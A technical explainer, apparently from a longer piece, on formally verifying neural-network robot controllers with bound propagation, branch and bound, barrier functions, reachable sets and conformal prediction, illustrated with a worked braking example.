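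The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which SafeAdapt applies to ranges of weights. It does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a neuron's input *z* lies between −1 and 3, and a later layer computes *z* − ReLU(*z*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(*z*) lies between 0 and 3, so interval bound propagation gives the difference a range of −4 to 3, although its true range is −1 to 0.

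Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the program α,β-CROWN reduces this error by using straight lines instead of ranges. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

In the example, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1), so the difference is at least 0.25z − 0.75, which is never below −1. Setting α to 1 gives an upper limit of 0, and both limits are exact. In larger networks, the lines give limits somewhat looser than the true range, and the program adjusts α to tighten them.

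The program starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the original inputs remain. For a function *F* that must stay positive, the result is

$$F(s) \ge a\cdot s + b \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in the box}$$

A linear function has its minimum at a corner of the box, so the program can calculate that minimum directly. If the minimum is positive, *F* is positive throughout the box.

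*F* can include more than the network. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the robot's equations of motion and the constraint into one function, and use similar lines for multiplication, sines and other operations. For a primitive, the box should include commands and disturbances as well as states.

### Splitting a box that the bounds cannot decide

At speeds v above 1.5 m/s, the tuned braking primitive stops in v²/3 − 3/16 metres. Between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s, that is 1.016 to 1.146 m. If the obstacle is 1.15 to 1.20 m away, the margin is at least 1.15 − 1.146 = 0.004 m, so every state within these ranges of speed and distance is safe.

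For distances from 1.00 to 1.20 m, the margin ranges from −0.146 to 0.184 m. The lower limit is too low for a proof of safety, and the upper limit is too high for a proof that every state fails. Branch and bound splits such a box and calculates new limits for each piece. Halving the speed range and quartering the distance range gives eight boxes, shown here with their margins in metres:

| Speed (m/s) | 1.00–1.05 m | 1.05–1.10 m | 1.10–1.15 m | 1.15–1.20 m |
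|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90–1.95 | −0.080 to 0.034: undecided | −0.030 to 0.084: undecided | 0.020 to 0.134: safe | 0.070 to 0.184: safe |
| 1.95–2.00 | −0.146 to −0.030: all violate | −0.096 to 0.020: undecided | −0.046 to 0.070: undecided | 0.004 to 0.120: safe |

Three boxes are safe, and in one box every state leads to a collision. The four undecided boxes lie along the curve that separates safe states from failing ones, and further splitting narrows the strip they cover. A box that contains even one violating state cannot pass, so this procedure cannot miss the band of violations.

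α,β-CROWN first searches for a violating state by following gradients, then tries the bounds without splitting the region, and splits it into boxes only if both attempts fail. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program usually cuts the side along which the linear bound varies most, because cutting all sides evenly soon produces too many boxes. For example, quartering every side gives 16 boxes in two dimensions and about 17 million in twelve. A humanoid's twelve-number command adds that many dimensions for each decision the planner makes during the run.

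### Barrier functions

A formula gives the braking robot's stopping distance, but for most primitives a program would have to follow the robot through many time steps. A barrier function replaces this long calculation with a condition that the program checks once per state. It assigns each state a number h(s), chosen so that every state with h(s) ≥ 0 satisfies the constraint. The condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(s) \quad \text{wherever } h(s)\ge 0$$

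for some positive α. The closer *h* gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A run that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore stays there, however long it lasts.

For the tuned braking primitive, h = x − v²/3 works. During a stop, the distance *x* shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed drops at the rate *b*, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{2v}{3}\,b$$

This is 0 when *b* is 1.5 m/s² and v/3 when *b* is 2 m/s². It is never negative, so every stop that begins with x ≥ v²/3 is safe. At 2 m/s, this proof covers distances of 1.333 m or more. Stops that begin between 1.146 and 1.333 m are also safe, but this barrier function does not prove it. The proof covers only stop orders. If the planner can command the robot to keep driving, the primitive has to start braking by itself before *h* falls below zero.

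Finding a suitable *h* for a complicated robot is difficult, so researchers often train a second network to provide it. Checking the condition only at sampled states does not guarantee that it holds at the others. In an experiment by Nath and colleagues, a safety filter based on such a learned barrier function kept a simulated vehicle safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. Li and colleagues recommend certified training, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the resulting controller and certificate took a fifth as long to verify as those trained on counterexamples.

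The problems that verifiers solve for control are still small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest for verifiers, which α,β-CROWN won. In the contest's set of neural certificates for control systems, the networks had two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifiers only had to analyse one pass through that network for small changes to a known image. A proof about a controller has to cover a wide region of states and the effects of the controller's actions on the robot.

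### Following a set of states forward

Without a barrier function, an engineer can compute forward reachable sets. A program takes a box of starting states, computes a new box containing every state the robot could be in one time step later, and repeats the calculation from there. If no box contains a forbidden state, the constraint holds up to the last computed step, but the proof does not cover later steps.

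The errors accumulate because each box includes some states that the robot cannot reach, and the next step's calculation includes those states too. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45° at every step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the calculated box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can make a safe robot appear to hit an obstacle.

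CLIPPER, a program introduced by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduces the error by carrying linear bounds across several time steps. It also splits boxes at intermediate steps. In two tests with 96 boxes each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box. The table gives the seconds that CLIPPER and an established tool, CORA, needed to prove a specification on some standard problems:

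| System | State dimensions | Hidden layers × neurons | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, adversarial training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
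| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools in the comparison could handle the last two problems. Docking has only four state dimensions and linear dynamics, so dimension alone does not explain the failure. One reason may be that its starting positions vary by about a third of the distance to the target, compared with about 0.5% for the unicycle. The two navigation controllers are the same size and perform the same task, but the adversarially trained one was much faster to verify with both tools.

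Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system for a car, whose controller receives images from a generative network. An earlier study had divided the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undetermined, more than a quarter of all the cells. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. One of CLIPPER's methods left out the network and checked whether drag alone would stop the car in time.

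Programs can compute reachable sets for larger systems, but the sets may be too loose for a proof. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, computed them for six linked quadrotors with 72 state dimensions. The calculation covered 100 time steps, or two seconds of flight, and took 0.2 seconds. In the position dimensions, the sets were on average 1.37 times the size of those found by sampling 100,000 runs.

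Longer runs were harder to bound tightly. When Shen and Chou lengthened the runs of a single quadrotor with a neural controller fivefold, the median volume of the calculated sets was 18.6 times that of the sampled ones, excluding cases where the calculated set grew without limit. Splitting the starting box lowered the ratio to 6.2 and reduced the share of sets that grew without limit from 42% to 24%.

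### Errors in the robot's estimate of its own state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can also verify a fixed controller. Instead of the best possible action at each step, Lin and colleagues use the action that the controller π chooses when its state estimate is wrong by *e*:

$$V_{\pi}(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \min_{e,\,w} V_{\pi}\big(f(s,\pi(s+e),w)\big)\Big\}$$

This is the discrete-time form, where ℓ(s) is the margin in the current state and *w* is the disturbance. If the robot starts in a state where V_π is at least zero, the controller keeps it safe. If a state is recoverable but has a negative V_π, the failure comes from the controller or its state estimate. For the braking robot with perfect estimates, these states form the thin wedge described earlier.

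In one case study, an aircraft steered along a runway using position and heading estimates from camera images. Each calculation used a three-dimensional state grid of about a million points and took at most two seconds. Lin and colleagues proved that the chosen starting state was safe if the estimation errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of the errors observed in test images. When the limits covered 99.7%, the calculation produced a sequence of errors that took the aircraft off the runway. They found other controller settings that remained safe at 99.7%.

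The rover's controller was a neural network, so α,β-CROWN first had to bound its output at each of 100 million combinations of state and time, which took about 30 minutes. The Hamilton–Jacobi calculation then took about 20 seconds. In a simpler rover test, the unsafe region computed by the established tool NNV 2.0 was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton–Jacobi one over a half-second horizon, and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The Hamilton–Jacobi method avoids much of the wrapping effect, but it still has the usual limits of a grid.

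### Certifying a small controller beneath a large planner

Generative motion planners, which produce whole paths from images or instructions, often have millions of parameters. According to Nath and colleagues, verifying a controller together with the robot's motion is practical only up to a few hundred neurons. When they tried a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the calculated sets grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

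One workaround leaves the planner unverified. The planner proposes a path, and a small network steers the robot along it. Once the path is fixed, the verifier has to analyse only the small network and the robot's motion. For a quadrotor with twelve state dimensions, the network had two hidden layers of eight neurons, and the proof covered 100 time steps and took 2,153 seconds.

The engineer certifies a library of paths in advance so that the robot can vary its behaviour. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the most similar certified path. In one test, a vision-language model planned paths for a wheeled robot. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 attempts when it followed the model's paths directly, while the library paths were proven safe for every state in the chosen starting region.

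In a two-level agent, the same approach limits the interface to a list of certified commands. A new planner can choose any command on the list, as long as the robot starts in the region where the proof holds. New obstacles require another check, but the stored reachable sets make it quick. In one of Nath and colleagues' tests, checking a new arrangement took 0.12 seconds.

### Conformal prediction

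Statistical methods can handle much larger networks because they only need to run them. Two tools in the 2026 contest included conformal prediction, which, as Ladner and colleagues note, gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The engineer records *n* calibration runs and gives each a score, such as the largest distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions. The engineer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and picks the one with rank

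$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

Conformal prediction uses the scores from previous runs to compute a value that a new run's score exceeds with probability at most δ. With 99 runs, the highest score gives a 99% guarantee. A 99.999% guarantee needs at least 99,999 runs, so conformal prediction still requires many runs to test for rare events.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run could have come in any order. Nath and colleagues point out that data from feedback-controlled robots often break this assumption. Replacing the planner also breaks it. Adaptive versions relax the assumption but guarantee only the average success rate over a long period. Even when the assumption holds, a 99% guarantee could exclude the braking robot's dangerous state, because few runs reach it.

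Shen and Chou's guarantees apply only to a learned model of the robot. To account for the model's error, they suggest enlarging the reachable sets using error bounds calibrated with conformal prediction. The combined guarantee would then be probabilistic, because the error bounds hold only with a certain probability.

### What a certificate depends on

A proof applies to a model of the robot, and small errors in that model can invalidate the proof. The box from 1.15 to 1.20 m passed with only 4 mm to spare at 2 m/s. If the real brakes responded just over 2 milliseconds late, the robot could hit the obstacle from a state that had been proved safe. Many proofs also treat time as discrete steps, so they do not cover what happens between steps. The runway proof was just as sensitive to the assumed errors in the state estimate.

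The verifier can also make errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a state very close to the limit can pass on one computer and fail on another. The contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a correct one. For a robot, requiring a positive margin larger than any plausible rounding error removes most of the risk from rounding.

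A certificate also applies only to one set of weights, so every fine-tuning run voids it. For the reference braking primitive, the barrier function h = x − v²/4 proves that every recoverable state is safe, because *h* stays constant while the robot brakes at 2 m/s². Under the tuned primitive, *h* falls at 0.5 m/s when the robot's speed is 2 m/s, even where *h* is zero. Rechecking an old barrier function with new weights is quick because it requires no long simulation. Here the check still passes up to 1.5 m/s and fails above it, so the fault is at the higher speeds. With other primitives, a failed check may only mean that the proof needs a new barrier function.

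A small average KL divergence doesn't preserve a certificate, because it sets no useful limit on the change in a rare state. The engineer can keep the weights inside a region that is already certified, as SafeAdapt does, or freeze a certified primitive and tune only the planner. The engineer can also bound the difference between the tuned and reference primitives over a whole box of states. The contest's new specification language supports this comparison by letting one requirement refer to several networks. If a verifier proves that the tuned primitive's deceleration is never more than 0.01 m/s² below the reference's, a stop from 2 m/s takes at most about 5 mm longer, and the old proof still holds wherever its margin was more than 5 mm.
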